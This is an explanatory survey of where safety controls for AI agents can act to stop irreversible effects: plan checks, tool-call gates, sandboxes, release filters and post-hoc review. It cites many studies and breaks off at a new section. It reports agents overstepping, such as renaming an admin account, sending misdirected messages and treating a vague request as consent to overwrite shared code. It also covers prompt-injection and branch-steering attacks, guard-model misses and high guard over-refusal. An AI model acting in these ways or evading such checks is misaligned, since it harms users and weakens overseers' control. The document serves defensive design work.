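# Where in an AI agent's operation safety controls should act to prevent irreversible effects

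## How an agent acts, and when an effect can no longer be taken back

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. The tools let it run commands, edit files, query services and send messages, so its mistakes can affect more than the text it writes. People can repair most of these mistakes. An effect is irreversible when no available action can restore what was there before, or when doing so would take an unacceptable amount of money or effort. Examples are a deleted backup, a transferred payment and a message that a customer has already read. Developers can put safety controls at several points in an agent's operation, from before it starts work to after the damage. The choice matters a great deal for irreversible effects. An early control can still prevent the harm, but it has to rely on plans and requests, because the record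 of what the agent did is available only later, when it may be too late to prevent the harm.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, carries out a request, such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a description of the working folder and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "print the contents of README.md". The harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model can now use the file's contents to return a call to edit it. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, and a single user request can lead to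 hundreds of calls before then. If the model makes a plan, the plan is also text in this loop, which the model writes and updates with a tool Codex provides.

The model only turns text into text. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* summarizes the process this way: the model chooses what to try, and the harness determines whether it happens. Many of the controls are possible because a developer can insert ordinary code between the request and its execution. That code can control only the actions that pass through it. For example, the sandbox in Codex (an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach) applies to the command-line tool that Codex supplies, but tools from outside providers have to enforce their own limits.

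Bolin's account also shows that an agent's closing message is a limited record for anyone checking its work, since the main product of a run is often the files the agent changed. The prompt is incomplete too, because when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far.

### Local changes and external effects

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of state that change as the loop runs: the agent's own context, meaning the text it has accumulated, and the state of the world outside. A developer can always cut the context back to an earlier step, but this does not reverse changes in the world. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent that had to ask a colleague in a simulated software company, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged into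 the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, the renaming and the misdirected message, and resetting the agent to the moment before its mistake would have undone neither.

An effect is a change that a tool call makes to files, data, services or people outside the model. Some effects are local, such as an edit to a file in the agent's working folder, which software controlled by the operator can still reach. Others are external and reach a bank, a mail server or a reader. The two kinds become final at different times. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses "commit" for the point at which an effect becomes lasting or externally visible and can no longer be undone automatically. A local edit can stay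 in a private copy of the folder and commit only when the harness moves it into the real one. A message commits when the harness sends it.

Computer scientists faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) used the term "real" actions for those that nobody can undo, such as operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, adds printers as an example and describes the standard precaution. Before sending any output, the system makes sure that it can recover the state that produced it, so that a restart after a crash never contradicts what the outside world has already received. This protects against crashes but not against output that was wrong when the program produced it, which is the main worry with an agent.

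### What it takes to undo something

Zhai and colleagues classify actions by what it would take to reverse them. Reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to reverse. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state. A sent email is only compensatable, because the sender can follow it with a correction but the first email stays in the inbox. Booking a ticket is also compensatable if the traveller can cancel it for a fee. Gray gives the example of an employer who underpays someone and then makes a second payment for the difference. Irreversible actions include settling a payment and deleting data that exists nowhere else. Even then, whether the money can be recovered depends on who received it, since a shop may refund a payment that a thief would keep.

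That dependence causes trouble for the scheme. Zhai and colleagues assign each tool a class and treat the share of reversible tools as something known before work begins. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, make the better case, that the class belongs to an action in its surroundings. They set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Somebody or something has recorded the earlier state in full.
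- The party that acted already has the power to write that state back, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Whether a file deletion is reversible depends on where copies exist and who can restore them, which can't be determined from the text of the command. The deletion is reversible if a complete copy exists on a separate system and the agent's operator can write it back. It is irreversible if there is no copy, or if the only copy is on the disk that the command wipes. If the only copy is in an archive that only another department can open, recovery is possible, but someone else has to do it. Waghmare and Sufi classify this last situation as "hard to recover" and would have the agent ask before each action in that class.

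In their tests, reopening a closed browser tab recovered an unsaved web-form draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. The test set-ups differed in more than the browser, so the results don't rank the browsers, but they do show that "close tab" is too broad a category to assign to a single reversibility class. Restoring can also cause damage. In all eight tests where a colleague had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved version removed both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work. Restoring a file can't undo a disclosure, because an outsider who has seen the contents still knows them.

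People also disagree about which class fits. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of those ratings, 75 matched the pair's own draft registry, and 67 put the tool in a less recoverable class than the registry did. People will therefore also disagree about when a rule such as "ask a human before anything irreversible" applies.

### A leak made of reasonable steps

So far, this section has considered each effect separately. Chen and colleagues' Cordon system holds effects back until it has checked the whole task. They begin with a scenario in which an agent makes four tool calls to find out why a company's service has gone down, and none of the calls looks wrong on its own.

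1. It reads the application's logs. Somewhere in them is an API key, the string that a program presents to a service in place of a password.
2. It runs commands that summarise the failures, and material from the part of the logs with the key passes into the summary.
3. It writes a note on how to fix the fault.
4. It prepares a message for the on-call team's channel on Slack, a workplace chat service, and draws on the summary to do so.

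An engineer would probably approve any one of these steps. Diagnosing an outage requires the logs, summarising them is routine, and the team expects a notification. But together the four steps carry a secret from the logs into a chat channel whose members may have no right to see it. The problem is the path from log to summary to message. Chen and colleagues call the record of such paths lineage, and they stress that it covers more than copied text, because a summary can derive from a secret without containing it word for word.

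This scenario is hypothetical, but it could happen without an attacker or a malfunction. If the message goes out, the company can cancel the key and issue a new one. This is a compensating action, which offsets an effect but cannot erase it. Anyone who copied the key before the company cancelled it could have used it.

### Five places for a control

Chen and colleagues sort existing defences into five groups by the point at which each one acts. The outage shows what would have been available to a control at each point.

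Before the agent plans, developers can train the model to give its operator's instructions priority over other text, or screen incoming material for prompt injection, which is text that someone has planted to make the agent follow their instructions. At this stage of the outage, the agent has only a legitimate request to diagnose a fault.

A gate at the tool call allows, blocks or escalates each request before it runs. It does this by applying fixed rules, asking a person, or using a guard model, which is a second model that judges safety. The gate can check the specific names, arguments and destinations in each request. In the outage, it would check four ordinary requests, one at a time.

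*During execution*, a sandbox restricts what the agent's code can reach. It could keep the agent away from the company's payroll files, but it would not stop this leak, because the task requires the sandbox to allow access to both the logs and the chat service.

Before release, the message exists but has not been sent. A filter can scan it for anything that looks like a key, which works if the key was copied unchanged from the logs but fails if the agent has paraphrased or encoded it. Alternatively, the harness can stage the message and the file changes, holding them in a private area while a checker examines them together with their lineage.

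*After the effect*, the operator reads the record, restores the note from an earlier version, cancels the key and apologises. The operator has the most evidence at this stage, but the message is already in the channel.

Other writers divide the sequence differently. *S³* (2026), a proposal for defence in several stages, divides it into before, during and after execution, while Wang and colleagues distinguish eight phases. Wang and colleagues also note that a commit can happen in the middle of a run. An agent that sends three messages commits three times, and a check on the finished task comes after all three unless the messages are held back. Unsafe runs do tend to leave signs at more than one point, and *AgentS4D* (2026) found this in 4,360 of 4,461 such runs.

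Writers use "pre-release" for two unrelated things. Chen and colleagues mean a check on an effect before it leaves. In ordinary software usage, a pre-release test is a test of the product before customers get it. Agents are tested this way too. *POLAR* (2026) describes ToolEmu, which emulates tool calls so that nothing real happens, as working "at pre-deployment". It is safer to call the second activity "testing before deployment" and keep "before release" for effects, though "before release" can still be unclear about what is being released. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) blocks unsafe runs "before release" with a guard model placed just ahead of the agent's final reply, partly because checking every tool call would slow the agent down. Here "release" refers to the reply, so the check comes too late to stop the agent from deleting a file ten steps earlier.

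### What a control has to go on

Chen and colleagues give the problem a compact formal statement. Write the run as a history

$$H = \langle e_1, e_2, \ldots \rangle,$$

where each event $e_i$ is an observation, a decision, a tool call, a result, a change of state, an approval or an external effect. Write $\mathrm{commit}(s,t)$ when side effect $s$ becomes lasting or externally visible at time $t$. At that time certain constraints apply, $C_t = (I_t, A_t, P_t)$: what the user currently wants, what authority the agent has, and what policy the system imposes. The run has gone wrong if some effect commits that the constraints do not allow:

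$$\exists s,t:\ \mathrm{commit}(s,t) \land \neg\,\mathrm{Allowed}(s, C_t).$$

The subscript on $C_t$ matters because a user may approve a payment at noon and withdraw the approval at one. The approval status that counts is the one in force when the money moves.

Every control $M$ receives only a part or summary of the history $H$ up to time $t$, which Chen and colleagues call its projection and write $\pi_M(H_{\le t})$. For a filter on outgoing messages, the projection is the text of the message. Suppose that a harmful history and a harmless one have the same projection. $M$ then receives identical input in both cases and cannot distinguish them. If it blocks, it raises a false alarm in the harmless run, and if it allows, it misses the harm in the other. Randomizing the decision does not avoid these errors, because a control that blocks this input with probability $p$ stops the harmless run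 with probability $p$ and lets the harmful one through with probability $1-p$, so its two error rates always add up to one.

The outage provides such a pair. Suppose the Slack message contains a string of forty random-looking characters. In one run, the string is the API key in encoded form. In another, the logs held no key, and the string is an error identifier that the on-call team needs. A filter that receives only the message must treat both runs the same way, however well it is designed. It could distinguish them if it also received the logs and the commands that built the summary.

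By this argument, a better classifier cannot make up for missing evidence. The argument does not establish how often such pairs occur in real work, which is a question for experiments, or where the missing evidence lies. Sometimes it lies early in the run. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a matched pair of runs in which an agent is asked to diagnose a failed software deployment, with the same tool permissions in both. In the harmless run, the agent adds a review step before it switches production traffic to a new version of the software. In the other, it replaces its goal and sets out to make the same switch without a review. The runs differ in the change of goal, and a control that examines goals can reject that change before the agent requests the switch.

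Designing a control therefore involves choosing both when it acts and how much of the history it receives. Chen and colleagues treat these as separate dimensions. A tool-call gate may receive a single request or everything that led up to it, and a filter that acts much later may still receive only the outgoing text.

A control's timing still limits what it can know. The history $H_{\le t}$ only grows, so a later control can draw on more of what the agent did, including the results of commands that looked harmless when requested. But once $\mathrm{commit}(s,t)$ has happened, no verdict on $s$ can prevent it. *S³* describes both sides of this trade-off: checks before execution lack information about risks that emerge later, and analysis of a finished run mostly comes too late to intervene.

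Taken alone, the formal account implies that the best time to judge an effect is the last instant before its commit, when the full history is available. But many effects can't be delayed until then or seen in advance. An agent often needs a service's real reply before it can take the next step, and some tools change systems that the harness cannot inspect. Chen and colleagues limit their guarantees to operations that pass through their system and whose effects it can observe. Some harms can also be recognized without the full history. A request to delete the only backup of a live database is alarming regardless of what came before it, and a gate that receives only the request can stop it.

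## The case for deciding before the agent starts work

An agent has not changed any files or sent any messages before its first tool call. If a check rejects the task at this point, there is nothing to undo, and the operator has lost only the effort of running the check. A plan also shows the whole intended sequence of steps. Huang, Hua and colleagues argue in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (2025) that this lets a reviewer find a danger that arises from several steps together, which a check on one request could miss.

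A late refusal can cause problems even when it works. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes an agent that handles alerts for a company's security team. The company requires its incident team's approval before anyone cuts a computer off from the network. If the agent's plan omits this approval, a check at the tool call will stop the agent from isolating the computer, but only at the end of a long investigation, and someone may have to undo changes the agent made along the way. A check of the plan finds the missing step at the start, so the agent can add it.

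### Ranking instructions and screening inputs

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that the operator's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank text in a web page or an email. The training examples contain conflicting instructions, and training rewards the model for following the higher-ranking one. Developers can also screen incoming material outside the model, using a classifier or guard model to check it for prompt injection before the harness adds it to the prompt. Because an agent keeps reading as it works, screening has to run again whenever new text arrives. Both methods are appealing because they can prevent many different harmful actions at once. If the model never adopts an attacker's goal, no later control has to recognise the harmful actions that would have followed.

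In tests, defences against prompt injection do badly when an attacker can keep trying. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) collect many of these results in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, though their company builds a competing kind of defence. In one study they cite, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to allow almost no successful attacks. Attackers who could adapt to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, come from tests in coding environments. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would have succeeded 99% of the time, so some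 cases must have been much harder to break than others. But 63% is far too high when the action cannot be undone, since the attacker needs to succeed only once. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also finds that cleaning inputs and separating roles help but are not yet reliable.

Narisetty and colleagues compare the problem to an old one in databases, where attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers solved it by setting the structure of each query in advance, so that the user's text could only fill in blanks. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so a model cannot apply the same solution internally.

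Software around the model can come closer. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an earlier system, UCM, that replaces the untrusted parts of a web page with labelled placeholders before the agent receives the page. The agent can learn about the hidden content only through a separate model, which can answer only with yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. The newer system's rules list trusted content rather than untrusted content, so a missing rule hides something trusted instead of exposing something untrusted.

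All of these defences are designed to stop attackers. In the Slack leak described earlier, an agent copied an API key from a log into a chat message, but nobody had planted malicious content, so ranking and screening would have had nothing to reject.

### Fixing the goal, permissions and budget

Limits on the task itself work against both attackers and honest mistakes. An agent with no credential for the payment system cannot pay anyone, whatever it reads or plans. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people give an agent its goals, constraints and budgets at the outset, including limits on money, time, energy and the amount of text the model processes.

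Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, applies the idea to a purchasing agent. The company gives it procurement tools and narrow credentials, restricts orders to approved vendors and requires a person's approval for any purchase above €5,000. Software enforces some of these limits later, when the agent calls a tool, but Koch argues that these checks work best when earlier decisions have already reduced what the agent can do. A vendor list is much easier to enforce on an agent that has only purchasing tools. A budget for the whole task also matters, because ten purchases of €4,900 each would spend €49,000 without any of them needing approval.

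Nikolaou and colleagues derive limits from the user's request. A model proposes obligations from a fixed list of forms, such as "this tool may run only after that one" or "only the requested side effects may occur". Ordinary code then rejects any obligation that mentions an unknown tool and translates the rest into formal rules. In one of their tests, the user asks the agent to check a bank account's history and change the password if something looks suspicious. The resulting contract can permit the password change and forbid a transfer. But its quality depends on how well the model interprets the request, and it cannot contain a limit that the user forgot to mention and nobody else supplied.

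Permissions are also coarse. Like a sandbox, they could not have prevented the Slack leak without also preventing the task.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, applies the database remedy to agents by fixing the structure of the task before any untrusted text arrives. Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate it with the task of finding Bob's email address in a chat channel and telling him about a meeting.

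1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and nothing from the channel. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python. In simplified form:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = extract("Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and attaches labels to the messages. The labels record where a value came from and who may read it.
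3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, extracts the address. The interpreter stores the answer under the name `address`, with labels that still trace it to the channel.
4. Before the last line runs, the interpreter gives the tool's name, its arguments and their labels to a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call.

Suppose someone posts an instruction in the channel to forward the company's payroll. Only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't call a tool or add a line to the program. The worst it can do is return the wrong address. A policy can then use the labels to refuse any recipient that came from an untrusted source.

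That policy would also stop the harmless request, since Bob's real address comes from the same channel. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar program with a more lenient policy, which requires a trusted subject and body but accepts an address from an untrusted email. Under that policy, the message is sent. Even with labels as evidence, whoever writes the policy has to choose between letting some harmful actions through and blocking some harmless ones.

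Labels could have prevented the Slack leak. If the interpreter had marked the logs as readable only by certain engineers, the summary would have carried the same restriction, and a policy could have blocked the agent from posting it to a channel with other members. This would have worked even if the agent had paraphrased or encoded the key. But it would also have blocked a summary that didn't contain the key, unless someone had labelled the sensitive parts of the logs separately. CaMeL makes this check at the tool call, so only part of its protection comes from deciding early.

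The main test of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in settings such as banking, travel and office work. Narisetty and colleagues report that in the 2025 results, CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 model solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection attack of the kinds CaMeL covers succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output.

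In 2026 Nikolaou and colleagues ran the same tasks with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and without any attacks. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97. In 17 cases, both CaMeL and their own extension of it blocked the plan. These were false alarms, since there were no attacks. In another 22, both systems allowed a plan that did not do what the user wanted. Those 22 cases show a risk of relying on labels, because a plan can be wrong even without an attack. For example, if the user asks the agent to delete old backups and the privileged model writes the wrong folder name into the program, the name counts as trusted, so the label checks would not block the deletion.

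### Checking the program before it runs

Since CaMeL's plan is a program, other software can examine it before any tool runs. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the program into a map of every state it could pass through and uses a model checker, a tool that searches all the paths, to look for violations. One rule for the security team's agent is

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{isolate host} \Rightarrow \text{approval requested}),$$

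where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "in every state on every path". If some path isolates a computer without requesting approval, the checker returns that path, and the privileged model uses it to repair the plan. The rule establishes that the program asks for approval. Whether the incident team agrees is something the agent can find out only during the run.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven flawed plans for this agent, each of which broke a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules about order and completion that CaMeL's policies were never designed to express, so the result shows what the extension adds but gives little evidence of how often such flaws occur. The AgentDojo result is more useful for deciding when controls should act. CaMeLoT could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 tool policies there before the run. The rest depended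 on facts available only during the run, such as who had access to a shared file at that moment.

### Having a guard model review the plan

Many agents write their plans in ordinary language, which a model checker cannot process. Huang and colleagues trained a guard model, Safiron, to review such plans before the agent's first action. It returns a verdict, a risk category (one of eight) and a short explanation.

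Safiron was trained on synthetic plans because records of harmful ones are scarce. A language model wrote a harmless plan for an invented scenario, and a model then added a risk in one of four ways. It altered a single step, replaced several steps, diverted the rest of the plan towards a new goal, or diverted the middle and kept the original last step. About 20,000 training examples remained after implausible ones were filtered out. Safiron started as Ministral-8B, a small open model, and learned first by imitating labelled examples and then by reinforcement learning. It received half the reward if it flagged a risky plan but chose the wrong risk category. The mix of examples mattered more than the number. Moving from three harmless plans per risky one to four risky plans per harmless one raised detection by 15 to 20 percentage points, while using five times as much data often raised it by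 only two to five.

For testing, Huang and colleagues built Pre-Exec Bench, which contains 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans. Eight open models wrote the plans, and all three reviewers had to approve each pair. Huang and colleagues report accuracy and the share of risky plans detected, which together determine the false-alarm rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Risky plans caught | Harmless plans flagged (calculated) |
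|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 94.9% | 97.3% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 42.5% | 99.0% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 79.3% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.2% | 60.2% | 31% |

GPT-5 flagged nearly every plan, so it caught nearly all the risky ones. Safiron is far better at catching risky plans without flagging safe ones, but its training data and the benchmark used the same four ways of inserting risks, which gave it an advantage. In a smaller test, human experts wrote the risks into plans from two systems of cooperating agents, with 50 harmful and 50 harmless plans for each system. Safiron's accuracy fell somewhat but stayed above 90% when a second component converted the plans to a common format.

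Even a 7% false-alarm rate would be a burden in ordinary use, where most plans are harmless. If one plan in a thousand were risky, Safiron would raise about 69 false alarms for every risky plan it caught.

### What a plan leaves out

Pre-Exec Bench contains only risks that someone wrote into the plan. Many harmful actions look harmless in a plan because the danger lies in a file's contents, a command's result or a side effect that nobody expected. A plan for the Slack leak would have listed only routine steps, because nobody knew yet that the API key was in the logs. *StepGuard* (2026), which proposes a guard model for individual tool calls, similarly criticizes Safiron's training data for not modeling the sequence of actions and their results.

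An agent's plan can also change after a reviewer approves it. In Codex, the coding agent described earlier, the plan is text that the model can rewrite as it works, and nothing forces the agent to follow it.

The best reply to both points is to make the plan binding, as CaMeL does. The interpreter runs only the program that the privileged model wrote, so nothing the agent reads can add an action to it. An operator can search the program for irreversible calls before it starts. If no branch contains a payment or a deletion, no web page or email can cause one through the agent, an assurance that reviewing an ordinary agent's plan cannot provide.

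The reply depends on being able to tell what a tool does from its name. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their basic action is a click at some position, which might log in or delete data depending on what is on the screen, so one can tell very little from a list of permitted clicks about their effects.

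Their work also shows how much planning for surprises adds to a plan. The privileged model has no access to the screen, so it has to write a branch for each situation that might arise, such as a cookie banner covering the page. Plans for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while plans for computer use averaged 41.1 and 39.7. About half of each computer-use plan was fallback steps that never ran.

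Foerster and colleagues then tested the system on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. With CaMeL's design, it solved 62 of them (57%) in at least one of five attempts and 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The first-attempt rate matters more here because an agent can't repeat an irreversible action, such as a payment, until it gets it right.

### When the task depends on what the agent reads

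How well a fixed plan handles new information depends on what the information is used for. If it only supplies a value, such as Bob's address, the plan can stay fixed, and the system can deal with the uncertain value by using the labels or asking the user.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that call other agents. It guarantees that untrusted data cannot add new branches to the plan, but the data can still select among the existing ones. An attacker who controls what the agent reads may therefore be able to push it into a harmful branch, and Foerster and colleagues found that their added checks did not reliably prevent this. So an irreversible action is safe in such a plan only if it would be acceptable even when the program reaches it by mistake. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reduces the danger by giving each branch its own list of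 permitted tools and destinations. If the task needs a security-critical value that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied, the system asks the user before it commits to the plan.

The hardest tasks are those where what the agent reads determines what it should do next. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks of this kind. Each requires the agent to revise its plan and to follow some helpful instructions from third parties. Defences that rely on an initial plan, including CaMeL, lost much of their usefulness on it. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL also completed none of the tasks with any model, so the result is weak evidence that it can protect a working agent.

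The need for replanning may not explain the whole failure. *AutoDojo* also sorts the 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. The request leaves the action itself open in only 12 tasks. It leaves open only details such as names or amounts in 30, and it is fully specified in the other 18. CaMeL also needs policies written for each set of tools, which is why *AutoDojo* omits it from its own runs on these tasks. Better policies might let CaMeL complete more of the simpler tasks.

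A plan fixed in advance cannot handle a request such as "do what this email asks", because the privileged model cannot write a program for instructions it is not allowed to read. Planning one step at a time does not solve this if the planner still cannot read the results. Foerster and colleagues tried that design, and it solved a third of a 60-task set on the first attempt, compared with 42% for the fixed plan, while adding many times more text processing. Narisetty and colleagues note that the current answer is to have the user approve the action. The user must then judge a request that an attacker may have written, and a user who must approve many such requests will tire of reading them carefully.

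## The case for checking each tool call

A tool call is where the model's text turns into an action. A plan might contain the step "clean up old branches", but the call that carries it out must specify which code branches to delete and whether to delete them from the developer's machine or the team's shared server. Blocking the call before it runs prevents all of its effects.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds that ordinary software can check a tool call reliably because the call consists of a tool name and arguments of known types, whereas the model's reasoning is free text. The check also works regardless of what led to the call. If an agent tries to delete the wrong branches, refusing the call prevents the deletion whether the agent misread its instructions or followed instructions on a web page.

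Checking each tool call also works for requests such as "do what this email asks", which a plan fixed in advance can't handle because the steps depend on the email. A gate can check the specific call the agent makes after reading it. Refusing a call need not end the task, since the harness can return an error message and let the agent try another way.

### Fixed rules

Progent's rules allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet stated conditions. Suppose an agent is tidying a folder of drafts and the operator wants it to delete nothing else. In slightly simplified notation, the rules could be:

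```
forbid delete_file
  when { not (path match "^/work/drafts/[a-z0-9-]+\.txt$") }
  fallback return "Only text files in /work/drafts may be deleted."

allow delete_file
  when { path match "^/work/drafts/[a-z0-9-]+\.txt$" }
```

The pattern covers text files directly inside the drafts folder. If the agent requests `delete_file("/work/backups/november.tar")`, the gate proceeds as follows:

1. It collects the rules for `delete_file` and puts the "forbid" rules first.
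2. It inserts the path into the first condition. The path does not match the pattern, so the condition is true and the rule applies.
3. It discards the call and returns the message to the agent, which can continue with the task.

A request to delete `/work/drafts/old-intro.txt` does not trigger the first rule but satisfies the second, so it runs. If no rule applies to a call, Progent blocks it. A looser pattern that required only that the path begin with `/work/drafts/` would let the agent delete the backup at `/work/drafts/../backups/november.tar`, because `..` means "go up one folder".

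Few people would write such rules for every task, so Progent has a language model write them from the user's request and revise them as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to carry out a to-do list in an email. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The list asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack, so the model proposes rules that let the agent read emails and send Slack messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits the Slack permission to messages for that name. The agent then reads the recent emails, one of which contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider.

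Because planted text could influence the model that revises the rules, ordinary software checks each revision. Write $A(P)$ for the set of calls that a policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

that is, if it allows nothing that the old one did not. Any other revision needs approval. Narrowing the Slack permission passes this test. Permission to forward the inbox fails it, so the agent cannot gain that permission unnoticed even if the injection fools the model. But the legitimate email and Slack permissions failed the test as well, and whoever approves revisions has to tell the two kinds apart.

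On AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test CaMeL, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the agent about as useful as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every revision automatically to imitate a careless user. The subset check therefore didn't contribute to the results, which measure how well a model writes rules. No such rule can stop an attack that uses only permissions the task needs, such as one that steers a shopping agent towards the attacker's product. The same limit applies to honest mistakes. The rules above protect the backups, but the agent can't use them to work out which drafts its user still wants.

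A rule can ask the user to decide whether a tool call should go ahead. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) describe rules made of an event, a condition and a response. One of their rules pauses a bank transfer and asks the user to confirm it if the recipient is not a verified family member. To test the approach on code, they gave an agent risky instructions in 25 categories. Their hand-written rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, and some of the unflagged programs were harmless too. Wang and colleagues had written the rules from descriptions of the same 25 risks, which gave the rules an advantage. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a tenth of the cases stopped 87% of the risky programs in the rest.

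### Guard models

A rule covers only the dangers its author thought of, but a guard model can judge an unfamiliar command by its likely effect and by what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives the most detailed public figures for a guard model in everyday use. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode a guard model handles the approvals that a person would otherwise give.

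Most calls do not reach this guard model. Claude Code automatically allows calls that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which a developer can review and undo through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other calls go to the guard model, which works in two stages. The first stage is told to block when in doubt and gives a one-word verdict. If it blocks the call, the second stage reconsiders the same evidence and reasons before it answers.

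The guard model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes all of the agent's stated reasons so that they cannot sway the guard toward a bad decision, and removes the results of tool calls because they can contain planted instructions. Without those results, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the guard cannot determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented the name.

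According to the earlier formal argument, giving a control less evidence cannot make it better at telling harmful runs from harmless ones. Yet when Anthropic also gave the guard the agent's messages and the tool results, the guard did worse on a set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped. The argument assumes an ideal judge, whereas a real model can be distracted or persuaded by what it reads. The guard missed the fewest cases when Anthropic withheld the user's messages as well as the agent's messages and tool results, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

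| Guard | False alarms (10,000 real calls) | Misses (52 real cases of overstepping) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release calls that the first stage blocked, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. The 17% is uncertain because, with a sample of 52, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the history of the shared code.

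A false alarm usually leads to just one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code prompts the user. Since false alarms cause so little disruption, an operator might prefer to use the first stage alone for a short list of irreversible calls. It would block about one harmless call in twelve, but it would miss fewer than half as many harmful calls as the full check.

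Other guard models make very different trade-offs. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of them with its own guard model on AgentHarm, a benchmark of 176 harmful and 176 harmless user requests. The first column of figures below is the benchmark's score for how fully the agent, GPT-4o, carried out the harmful requests.

| Guard | Harmful tasks carried out (0 to 1) | Harmless requests refused |
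|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.00 | 68% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.02 | 31% |
| Lakera ChainGuard | 0.02 | 99% |
| AgentMonitor | 0.07 | 56% |
| NeMoGuard-8B | 0.12 | 38% |
| SafeMCP | 0.17 | 1% |
| RL-Guard | 0.36 | 1% |
| Safiron | 0.45 | 3% |

Several of these guards block a lot of harmless work along with the harmful work. Safiron caught 97% of the risky plans in its own benchmark but barely changed the result here. This test put it at a disadvantage because it was built to review plans rather than single steps, but the gap is still a reason not to trust a guard's score on data that resembles its training data. The same caution applies to SafeMCP, whose training used tools from AgentHarm, though not its test requests.

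### Predicting what a call will do

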